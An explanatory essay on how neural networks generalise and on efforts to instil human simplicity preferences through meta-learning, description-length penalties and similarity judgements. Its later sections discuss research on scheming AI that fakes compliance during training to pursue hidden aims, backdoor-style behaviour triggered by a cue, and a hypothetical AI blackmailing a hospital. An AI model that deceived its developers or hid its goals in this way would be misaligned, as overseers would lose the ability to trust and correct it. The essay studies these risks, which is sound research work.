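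Prompt optimisation doesn't always improve even ordinary accuracy. In an appendix, *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that an automated search over prompts didn't reliably improve results and in one case made them worse, so the researchers kept their original prompts. They used only 25 examples for the search and 25 for evaluation, which is too few to support a general conclusion.

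A commenter on *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* noticed big similarities between that work and imitative generalisation, and knew of no empirical work on the original proposal. A small test now looks feasible. Researchers could take photographs with misleading backgrounds, have a language model draft rules for labelling them, ask people to score the rules, and ask other people to apply the winning rule to pictures with new backgrounds. Having a language model do the scoring and labelling as well would be cheaper. But fine-tuned models have generalised in ways that surprised researchers, and they can react strongly to details that people would ignore. Using one in place of people could therefore bring back the kind of prior the proposal is meant to replace.

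## Can human preferences be built into a network?

Imitative generalisation leaves a network's preferences unchanged, so it has people choose the rule. Another approach is to change those preferences so that ordinary training leads a network to generalise more as people do. Learned activation functions, stylised images and inoculation prompting already change which rules a network learns easily, but none is based on a general account of what people prefer. Researchers have tried to build such an account into a network's starting weights, loss or internal representations.

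### Choosing the starting weights

A network's starting weights affect which solution training finds. In the two-weight model, training from (0, 0) ended at (1, 2) and training from (4, 0) ended at (4.2, 0.4), although both solutions fit the same example. Meta-learning uses this effect by searching for starting weights from which a network can learn any task of a certain kind from a few examples.

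McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, applied this to formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Their method has four steps:

1. Write the preference down as a Bayesian model. Theirs defines each language by randomly combining parts such as "either of these" and "one or more copies of this", so languages that need fewer parts are more probable.
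2. Draw a language from the model, copy the network and train the copy on some of the language's strings.
3. Test the copy on other strings from the same language, then adjust the original network's weights so that a new copy would do better.
4. Repeat with new languages, 25,000 in all, and start the real task from the final weights.

In its basic form, step 3 replaces the starting weights M with

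M − γ ∇L(M′),

where M′ stands for the copy's weights after training, L for its loss on the test strings and γ for the step size. The gradient is with respect to M, so the computer has to trace the effect of the starting weights through every step of the copy's training. That makes each task much more expensive than ordinary training.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 languages it had not previously been trained on, which Yang and Piantadosi had used to test a Bayesian learner. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner to reach the same score. The network with meta-learned weights needed almost as few as the Bayesian learner. It also took at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days.

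The benefit for English was much smaller. After training on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to children, the meta-learned network had a perplexity of 19.66, compared with 19.75 for an ordinary one. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A starting preference makes little difference when there is this much training text and the test text comes from the same source. With a small network and one thirty-second of the text, McCoy and Griffiths's 2023 preprint reports a larger gap, 51.2 for the meta-learned network and 57.4 for the ordinary one.

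To check that they had transferred the intended preference, McCoy and Griffiths removed parts from the Bayesian model. Without the part for repetition, the network learned languages with repetition more slowly, as expected. On English, they had predicted that a part for matching two stretches of a string would make the network assign higher probability to repeated sentences, but networks trained without that part showed the same effect. They conclude that the method reliably transfers a preference on tasks like those in meta-learning, but that its effects on other tasks are harder to predict. This limit is important for alignment, which is mostly concerned with those other tasks.

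McCoy and Griffiths also had to adapt the Bayesian model to their method. When they drew 10,000 languages from Yang and Piantadosi's prior, 94.4% contained only one string, so they used a different set of parts. Even a good model of human preferences might therefore need changes before it could supply useful training tasks.

### A preference for simplicity or a useful counter?

A network could learn faster after meta-learning without acquiring a preference for simple languages. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested this by changing the languages the network trained on. They created 5,000 languages of varying description length and favoured those with short descriptions in some runs and those with long descriptions in others. If meta-learning transferred this preference to the network, the runs that favoured long descriptions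 should have produced worse learners. The networks from both sets of runs learned about equally well.

Practising on a single language could also help as much as practising on all 5,000, provided the language required counting. This worked, for example, with strings of equal numbers of As, Bs and Cs in that order. Languages that a machine that cannot count can recognise helped little. Goodale and colleagues infer that the network had learned a counter it could reuse. When they repeated the experiment with a similar type of network that earlier work had found unable to count, meta-learning gave no benefit.

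They didn't look inside the networks for a counter, and they tested only nine target languages. But their explanation also covers McCoy and Griffiths's experiment, which removed parts of the Bayesian model. Removing repetition makes languages with repetition improbable and also deprives the network of practice with repetition, and either would slow learning.

Tarshish and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*. A Bayesian prior counts against an implausible hypothesis throughout learning, whereas meta-learning only moves the starting point and leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose meta-learning had settled on (5, 0) as the start for the two-weight model, because most of its practice tasks had one-cause solutions near there. Given an example with x1 = 1, x2 = 2 and the answer 10, gradient descent would end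 at (6, 2), which uses both causes. Someone who preferred a single cause would choose (10, 0) or (0, 5). The starting point favours solutions close to (5, 0) rather than solutions with few causes.

Well and colleagues trained one of McCoy and Griffiths's published networks for longer. The original procedure stops after 6 to 15 passes through a small training set. When they continued for about 55 passes, the loss on the training strings kept falling while the loss on new strings rose, most clearly for languages where few of the test strings had appeared in training. The original score was also based on only the 25 most frequent strings. For strings of As followed by equally many Bs, a network that had learned the rule could predict where a string should end for any number of As. A network trained on 1,000 examples got a perfect score but could do this only up to 38 As, and training on 100,000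 examples raised the limit to 45.

The comment's experiments are convincing in themselves, though three of its four authors, Orr Well, Nur Lan and Roni Katzir, work on the rival method of penalising description length. The network seems to have learned an imprecise counter, which fits Goodale and colleagues' explanation well. The experiments do not show that it merely memorised its 1,000 training strings, since the longest had only 16 As. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* proposes learning an explicit prior over weights from many datasets, which would come closer to what Well and colleagues mean by a prior.

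### Putting the examples in the input

Another kind of meta-learning keeps the weights fixed while the network learns a new task. The network receives the examples and a question as a single input and predicts the answer. Its designers first train it on many such inputs, each from a different task, until it can learn a new task from the examples in its input. Bayes' rule, with the distribution of tasks as the prior, gives the prediction that minimises expected loss, so here the training objective does reward matching the prior. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) even argue that a meta-learned model can replace the corresponding Bayesian one.

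Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used this method to teach a network to recombine known parts. People and networks saw 14 instructions in an invented language, along with the rows of coloured circles they stood for. One word might mean red, and another might change the order or number of circles. Both then had to carry out ten instructions that combined the words in new ways. Lake and Baroni report that the network recombined the parts as systematically as people did, which critics of neural networks had long said was impossible. The network also made errors like people's, but partly because the researchers had written preferences into the training tasks by hand.

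In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) learn such details from people instead. They first train a transformer to imitate a Bayesian model, then continue training it on human answers. In one task, a hidden program produces numbers between 1 and 100, and people see a few of them and judge which others it is likely to produce. After the first stage, the transformer's predictions on 5,100 such judgements correlated with the Bayesian model's at 0.997, so it had learned the model's preferences for this task almost exactly.

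The second stage improved predictions in all four tasks. This table shows how well each model predicted answers it had not been trained on, with numbers closer to zero being better.

| Task | Bayesian model | Network trained to imitate it | Network trained only on human answers | Network trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing numbers | −31,333 | −31,436 | −31,465 | −28,158 |
| Piantadosi and colleagues' "wudsy" concepts | −79,023 | −77,250 | −106,926 | −69,424 |
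| Shepard's three-feature categories | −5,554 | −5,601 | −5,925 | −5,261 |
| Invented instructions | not reported | −466 | −1,654 | −344 |

Training on human answers moved the network towards simpler rules than the Bayesian model favoured. For the "wudsy" concepts, the rules that best described the network's answers contained 2.2 fewer operations on average. When the hidden program had produced 66 and 78, the Bayesian model favoured "multiples of 6" and gave "even numbers" a probability of 0.05. The network trained on both sources gave "even numbers" a probability of 0.46, which was closer to people's judgements.

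This is the most direct attempt so far to put a measured human prior into a network. The improvement also carried over to 11 "wudsy" concepts that were missing from the human training data, so the network had not just memorized answers. But it had learned to predict people's answers, including their mistakes, and on the "wudsy" task it chose the correct answer no more often than before the second stage. The network has 30 million weights, tiny by current standards, and Lake and colleagues trained a separate one for each task.

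Networks can also learn people's preferences from language. In *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases*, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained artificial agents on visual tasks and also had them predict representations of descriptions people had written. The agents then behaved more like people. Programs describing the tasks had the same effect, and worked better when they could use a library of reusable parts. This fits the evidence that people build hypotheses from reusable parts. Kumar and colleagues note that the method still needs tests in larger, more realistic settings.

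Two other projects start from large pretrained models. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) states each hypothesis in English, translates it into a Python program to check it against the examples, and fits the prior to human judgements by training a small network on top of a large one. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained large language models to imitate Bayesian updating, and the models became better at reasoning about probabilities in general, so imitating an ideal learner works on large models too. But their result is about how a model revises its beliefs, and a model could do that perfectly while starting from a prior that no person would share.

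### Paying for every bit

The second route puts the preference into the loss, where it applies to every task and for as long as training lasts. Lan, Katzir and colleagues train networks to minimise description length. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, write the quantity to minimise as

|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the length of the network in bits and |D:H| is the usual loss. The only addition to ordinary training is therefore a charge for the network itself.

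Ordinary weight penalties measure something else, although they look similar. Suppose we write each weight as a fraction, using one bit for its sign and 2b − 1 bits for a whole number with b binary digits.

| Weight | Penalty on squared size | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, or 1/2 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.4999, or 4,999/10,000 | 0.2499 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 21 |

The penalty on squared size slightly prefers 0.4999 to 0.5 and strongly discourages 1,000, even though 1,000 is a simple number. It also lets a network hide information in the digits of a small weight. A weight between 0 and 1 could store 100 yes/no labels in its first 100 binary digits at a penalty of less than 1. Description length charges at least 100 bits for a typical set of labels stored like this, so the network gains nothing by memorising them. (Musat's theorem, which links small weights to short programs, rules out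 this trick by giving every weight a fixed number of digits.)

Penalizing description length also protects a correct rule from chance variation in the data. Suppose a language consists of strings of As followed by equally many Bs, and one string in three should be AB. If 36% of 1,000 training strings happen to be AB, the ordinary loss is lowest when a network predicts 36%. That prediction saves only about 2.3 bits over the whole training set, while writing 9/25 takes 12 bits more than writing 1/3, so minimizing total description length favors the correct value of 1/3.

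In 2022, Lan, Geyer, Chemla and Katzir trained small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, to minimise description length. Some of the networks learned to count exactly, and the researchers proved them correct for strings of any length. In 2024, Lan, Chemla and Katzir showed that, for one such language, the correct network is not an optimum of the ordinary loss, with or without the usual weight penalties. Abudy and colleagues extended the comparison to more tasks in 2025. When they started training from a perfect solution, the ordinary loss and the standard penalties pushed the network away from it, whereas description length favoured the perfect solution over approximate ones. This is strong evidence that the objective matters, because a failure to find the right solution can't explain why a network that started there moved away.

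The main drawback is that the search is difficult. Gradient descent relies on calculating how a tiny change in each weight affects the total, but the length of a weight does not change smoothly. Changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.4999 raises its length from 5 bits to 53, and changing it again to 0.49 (49/100) lowers it to 25. Adding or removing a connection is also all-or-nothing. Lan and colleagues therefore used an evolutionary search in 2022, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones. This works for a handful of units, but it finds useful changes by trial and error, whereas a gradient shows how to adjust a billion weights at once. Goodale and colleagues give the same reason for considering such measures unsuitable for large networks, and the published successes are all on small ones.

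Of the three routes, penalising description length most clearly builds in a preference for simplicity, rather than just good results on some tasks. But it favours networks with short descriptions in a code the researchers chose. In the experiments with logical categories, people found AND easy and exclusive-or hard, but a code for networks need not give exclusive-or a longer description. To match the human preference, the description lengths would have to be fitted to human behaviour, like the weights that Piantadosi and colleagues estimated for logical operations.

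### Matching human similarity judgements

The third route avoids writing down a measure of simplicity at all. It asks people which things are alike and adjusts a network's internal representations to agree. Psychologists often collect such judgements by showing people three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. To make a network answer the same question, one can calculate the similarity s between its internal activity for each pair of pictures. The probability that it treats pictures i and j as the matching pair, leaving k as the odd one out, is then

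e^s(i,j) / (e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k)).

Suppose the pictures show a husky on snow, a husky on grass and a polar bear on snow. A network that relies mainly on backgrounds might give the two snowy pictures a similarity of 3, the two huskies 1, and the remaining pair 0. It would match the huskies only 11% of the time. Training on human answers would raise the similarity of the huskies and lower that of the snowy pictures. If training swapped the two values, the network would match the huskies 84% of the time.

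Changing similarities in this way also changes which rules are easy to learn. In the two-weight model, measuring x2 in smaller units made gradient descent rely on it more. Enlarging the differences between animals and shrinking those between backgrounds should similarly make a network rely more on the animal, even when its new training pictures show huskies only on snow.

Muttenthaler and colleagues applied the idea to large image models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025). People organise concepts at several levels, from fine distinctions to broad ones such as living and non-living, but image models capture only some of these levels. The researchers first trained a teacher model to imitate human similarity judgements. They then used it to generate judgements for far more images than people could judge, and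 retrained several existing image models on the results.

The retrained models agreed better with people on a range of similarity tasks, including a new set of judgements that covered several levels of abstraction. They also got better at learning new categories from a few examples and at recognising pictures unlike those in their training data. Nobody had trained the models on those tasks, so the gains suggest that the human judgements changed how the models generalise, not just how they perform on similarity tasks.

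This route has the best evidence at scale, since it works on large pretrained models and uses ordinary gradient descent. It requires human judgements, and the teacher reduces the number needed by extrapolating from them, so the result depends partly on how the teacher generalises. The evidence also comes from pictures, which people can compare at a glance. Most people could not reliably judge how similar two proteins or two long financial plans are.

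It transfers something closer to a vocabulary than to a preference for simple rules. People would call two green emeralds alike whatever the date, so their judgements could steer a network away from grue. Those judgements would help less to decide the label of 110 in the three-feature example. "At least one feature" and "an odd number of features" use the same three features, and people's judgements of which objects look alike don't directly show which rule they would choose.

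## Would matching human simplicity be enough?

If one of these methods made a network rank hypotheses by simplicity just as people do, the network would probably recognise a husky by the dog's features rather than by the snow around it. Several alignment researchers doubt that people could also trust its aims, because they think a preference for simplicity, human or otherwise, does little to select good aims.

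### The bias that people and networks share

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argues that people and networks must already share most of their inductive biases, because both often generalise well from real data, which he thinks requires a simplicity bias. But he adds that simplicity bias alone does not produce alignment. Even if people and networks shared 99% of their biases, those would be the biases any system needs to learn from the real world.

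Hubinger made this argument in reply to a reader of his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. The talk includes an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a network learns to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped, the network classifies by colour and ignores shape. Hubinger attributed such results to inductive bias, while the reader thought training data mattered more. The reader argued that image networks rely on texture because engineers crop the training pictures at random, and many crops are too small to show a whole object but still show its texture. The reader said that networks reliably learn shapes when the crops are larger.

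Hubinger answered that it makes little sense to ask whether data or bias matters more, because changing either can change what a network learns. The experiments support him. Kim and colleagues shifted a network's preference for shape through training alone, and Teney and colleagues changed which clue a network used without changing its training examples. But the reader's view is useful in practice, because developers can often add examples that determine what the network learns. They can't do this for questions whose answers nobody can check, so differences in bias matter most there.

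The claim that people and networks share nearly all their biases is less convincing, partly because the 99% figure is an illustration rather than a measurement. Two learners can also generalise equally well while favouring different rules. Mingard found that trained and random networks had similar error rates but made different mistakes.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" are both short rules that fit its training. If the agent learned the second rule, it could later navigate skilfully to red objects and ignore a blue door. A general preference for short rules gives little reason to expect it to learn the first rule instead.

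### Values with many exceptions

A bias towards simplicity could also keep a model from learning good aims, even when the training data specify them perfectly. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) imagine developers who provide a constitution and thousands of pages of guidance. The behaviour the developers want has the lowest possible loss, but it includes many edge cases and moral distinctions. A cruder policy that ignores some of these would be slightly less accurate but much simpler, so a model with limited data might learn that policy instead.

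Their argument uses the learning coefficient, the measure of how much room there is around a solution. Let ΔL be the extra loss of the cruder policy and Δλ the amount by which its learning coefficient is lower. Ignoring smaller terms, an idealised Bayesian learner prefers the cruder policy until the number of examples, n, is large enough that

n / log n > Δλ / ΔL.

Suppose Δλ is 8, and the cruder policy goes wrong on one example in 10,000, adding 1 to the loss each time. The learner then switches to the intended policy after about 1.1 million examples, which include about 110 exceptions. If exceptions occur only once in a million examples, the switch takes about 150 million examples, including about 150 exceptions. A very rare moral dilemma may not appear that many times in the training data.

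The formula describes Bayesian learning, and gradient descent may behave differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers moved towards a solution with a low learning coefficient, then settled on a more complex one. This supports the idea that training can favour a simpler solution for a while. But the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one relied on memorisation, so a simpler solution is not always worse.

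A human sense of simplicity would surely make the same trade to some extent, since many people in the experiments with cartoon bugs followed a one-feature rule and missed the exceptions. People may simplify ethics too. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith describes someone who believes there are no moral facts but still prefers a simpler morality, because simpler theories tend to be true in subjects that do have facts.

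People have an advantage, however, because they rarely learn values from examples alone. Someone who understands why lying is usually wrong doesn't need many examples to see why a lie about a surprise party is harmless. That knowledge makes the exception simple to state. A network with the same knowledge might learn the intended policy quickly, but one with only the human preference for short rules could still learn the cruder policy.

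### Is a hidden aim simpler?

It would be a more serious failure if a system understood people's values perfectly and only pretended to share them. Such a system, known as a schemer, behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue some other long-term aim later. Because its behaviour in training can be identical to that of a system with good aims, Hubinger thinks the training method's inductive bias decides which one developers get.

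He compares the possible systems to three people who follow the Bible, an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says. Blaise Pascal, the philosopher who argued that belief in God is a good bet, follows it because of what he stands to gain or lose. There is only one way to be Christ and a few ways to be Luther, but a Pascal could care about almost anything. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* uses the same analogy and concludes that training will probably produce a schemer unless it systematically favours the other two types.

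In his talk, Hubinger makes this an argument about simplicity. He treats each system as a world model, a planning procedure and a goal. All three types of system need about the same world model and planning procedure to perform well, so they differ mainly in the goal. A Christ-like system's goal has to contain everything people want, and a Luther-like system's goal has to specify exactly what to obey. A schemer can have whatever long-term goal is simplest, such as collecting gold coins. Here "simple" means that the algorithm in the network's weights would take little code to write down.

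Carlsmith agrees that schemers can probably have simpler goals but suspects the advantage is tiny. He prefers to measure simplicity by how many parameters, or weights, a network uses. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept takes about a million parameters, so leaving one out would save a millionth of the model's parameters.

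A schemer can't save even that much, because it has to understand honesty to fake it. It can save only on the parameters needed to turn a concept it already has into a goal. "Pleasure" may be a simpler concept than "wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, but for someone who understands both, pursuing one may take no more parameters than pursuing the other. If a model had 2^50 concepts, 50 bits would be enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the schemer would save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

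Whether 50 is a small number depends on how training favours simplicity. Carlsmith thinks a simple algorithm most plausibly helps by freeing parameters for other work, in which case 50 spare parameters would hardly matter. If training instead followed a prior of 2^(−length), which Carlsmith doesn't assume, a 50-bit advantage would mean odds of about 10^15 to 1. Hubinger thinks developers might manage to overcome a disadvantage of 10 bits, but 10,000 bits could require them to change training fundamentally. He says nobody knows how large the disadvantage is.

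If training strongly favoured simple goals and "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training might produce a system with that goal even if every training task was about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this would happen. He allows that goals related to the training tasks might be easier to adopt, but that should also make the goal developers intended easier to adopt.

His full report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), also raises the possibility that faking compliance would not protect a schemer's goal. A schemer that wants paperclips fakes compliance to keep training from changing its goal, but one that wants staples would comply just as well, so training could replace one goal with the other. If training keeps simplifying goals, a system that knew this would have less reason to fake compliance.

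Scheming also takes extra computation, since the system has to work out that compliance serves its aim. Carlsmith treats this as the main argument against schemers based on the properties of the finished system. Hubinger accepts the point but doubts that developers will want training to favour fast algorithms. He cites translation models in which the smallest network that could fit the training data did worst on new text.

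### What the counting leaves out

Hubinger's comparison of Christs and Pascals is a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems, which have 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that fit the training answers has about 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions fail on new problems, yet trained networks do generalise. Belrose and Pope conclude that treating every possibility as equally likely is a mistake, and they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously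 in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Defenders of the counting argument reply that they weight the possibilities by simplicity. In the example of the tape filled by coin flips, suppose that, after the code all systems share, an aligned program needs 60 bits to specify the intended goal. A schemer needs 20 bits for an instruction to pursue some long-term goal and 40 bits for the goal, which can be anything. Each schemer is as long as the aligned program, and so equally likely, but there are 2^40 possible schemers, so together they are 2^40 times as likely as the aligned program.

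The same prior favours adding over memorising. A program that adds might take a few hundred bits, whereas storing the 992 answers would take about 14,000. In a second parody by Belrose and Pope, overfitting is simpler than generalising because a network could give the same answer to every new problem. The parody fails under this prior because the network would still have to store the training answers. A schemer doesn't need a stored list, because it can work out what its trainers want.

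The parodies therefore don't refute the weighted argument, but its defenders still need to show that networks resemble the tape. Belrose and Pope give several reasons for doubt. If "simple" just means that an efficient code gives a hypothesis a short name, calling schemers simple only repeats the claim that they are likely. Networks are also biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes, but a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. And deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of reasoning.

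They also doubt that a network will store its goal in a separate place. They imagine a hospital AI that generates many plans for operations and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate. It would not necessarily plot to prevent lawsuits by blackmailing the hospital, even though a short description of its inner objective might suggest that it would.

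These objections also have limits. Dubiński and colleagues tested fine-tuned models that behaved well until a small cue appeared, so large models can learn abrupt changes in behaviour, although the training of these models had included both kinds of behaviour. Writing out its reasoning also lets a model carry out more steps than its layers allow in a single pass.

| | What counts as simple | What follows for schemers |
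|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | a short program for the network's algorithm | an advantage that grows as human wishes get more complex |
| Carlsmith | few parameters | probably a very small advantage |
| Belrose and Pope | outputs that change little with the input | a disadvantage |

All three could be right about the same network, because they use different measures. There is better evidence that networks favour low sensitivity than that they favour short programs, which helps Belrose and Pope's case. But nobody has compared an honest assistant with a schemer on any of these measures, so a figure of 0.1% seems much too confident.

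A human measure of simplicity might count slightly against scheming. People tend to find an explanation less plausible when it has more causes, and explaining a schemer's good behaviour takes both a hidden aim and a plan. But this preference was mild in Lombrozo's experiments, and those experiments were about diseases.

### When the human sense of simplicity is wrong

A system that copied the human prior would also copy its mistakes, such as blaming a single disease when two are more likely, or penalising a flexible shape when flexibility is irrelevant. These habits would make a medical system less useful. But people correct some of these mistakes when they have better information. Developers could therefore try to copy the judgements people make after careful thought, which are closer to what Christiano had in mind.

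Humans don't share a single prior that an AI system could copy. People in the same experiment often choose differently, and an average of their preferences might match nobody's. But people with different inductive biases often manage to cooperate, so an AI system may not need an exact match. Nobody has compared the differences among people with those between people and large AI systems, so it is unknown how close the match needs to be.

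People's sense of simplicity also comes from a narrow range of experience. Carlsmith suggests that "threat" seems like a simple concept to people and "hydrogen" does not, because threats mattered more to our ancestors. In physics, hydrogen is the simpler of the two. A hydrogen atom usually has one proton and one electron, while a threat can depend on a stranger's intentions and what he is holding. Astronomers long preferred to explain the planets' motion with circles, adding more to fit the observations, until Kepler found that ellipses worked better. They could correct the mistake by checking predictions against the sky, but a mistaken preference could last much longer on questions that nobody can check.

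### Facts and aims

Even an imperfect match to human simplicity could help a system get facts right. If the world is simple in roughly the way people expect, a human-like prior leads to better predictions, and new data can correct some of its errors. Carlsmith points out that this reason for favouring simplicity does not apply to goals, because unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no "true goals" for a simplicity bias to help a system find.

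A system can therefore agree with people about every fact and still want something else. Hubinger's schemer is an example, since he assumes it understands exactly what its developers want. In his talk he also repeats Cotra's comparison with a child who inherits a large business and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some just want to keep the child happy, and some want to use the business for their own ends. All of them have a human sense of simplicity, so the child can't use that to decide whom to hire.

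Hubinger and colleagues make a looser comparison with evolution, which they present only as an analogy. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people mostly don't value that for its own sake, and some decide not to have children. But evolution shaped human brains over many generations, while developers can choose training examples and look inside a network as it learns.

To share its developers' aims, a system would have to infer them from examples and also adopt them as its own. A human prior could help with the inference, by making "get the coin" a more natural reading of the video game than "go to the right-hand end", but it would not ensure that the system adopts the aims it infers. Someone who read the insecure code used to fine-tune GPT-4o might well infer that its author was malicious but, unlike the model, would not normally start behaving maliciously.
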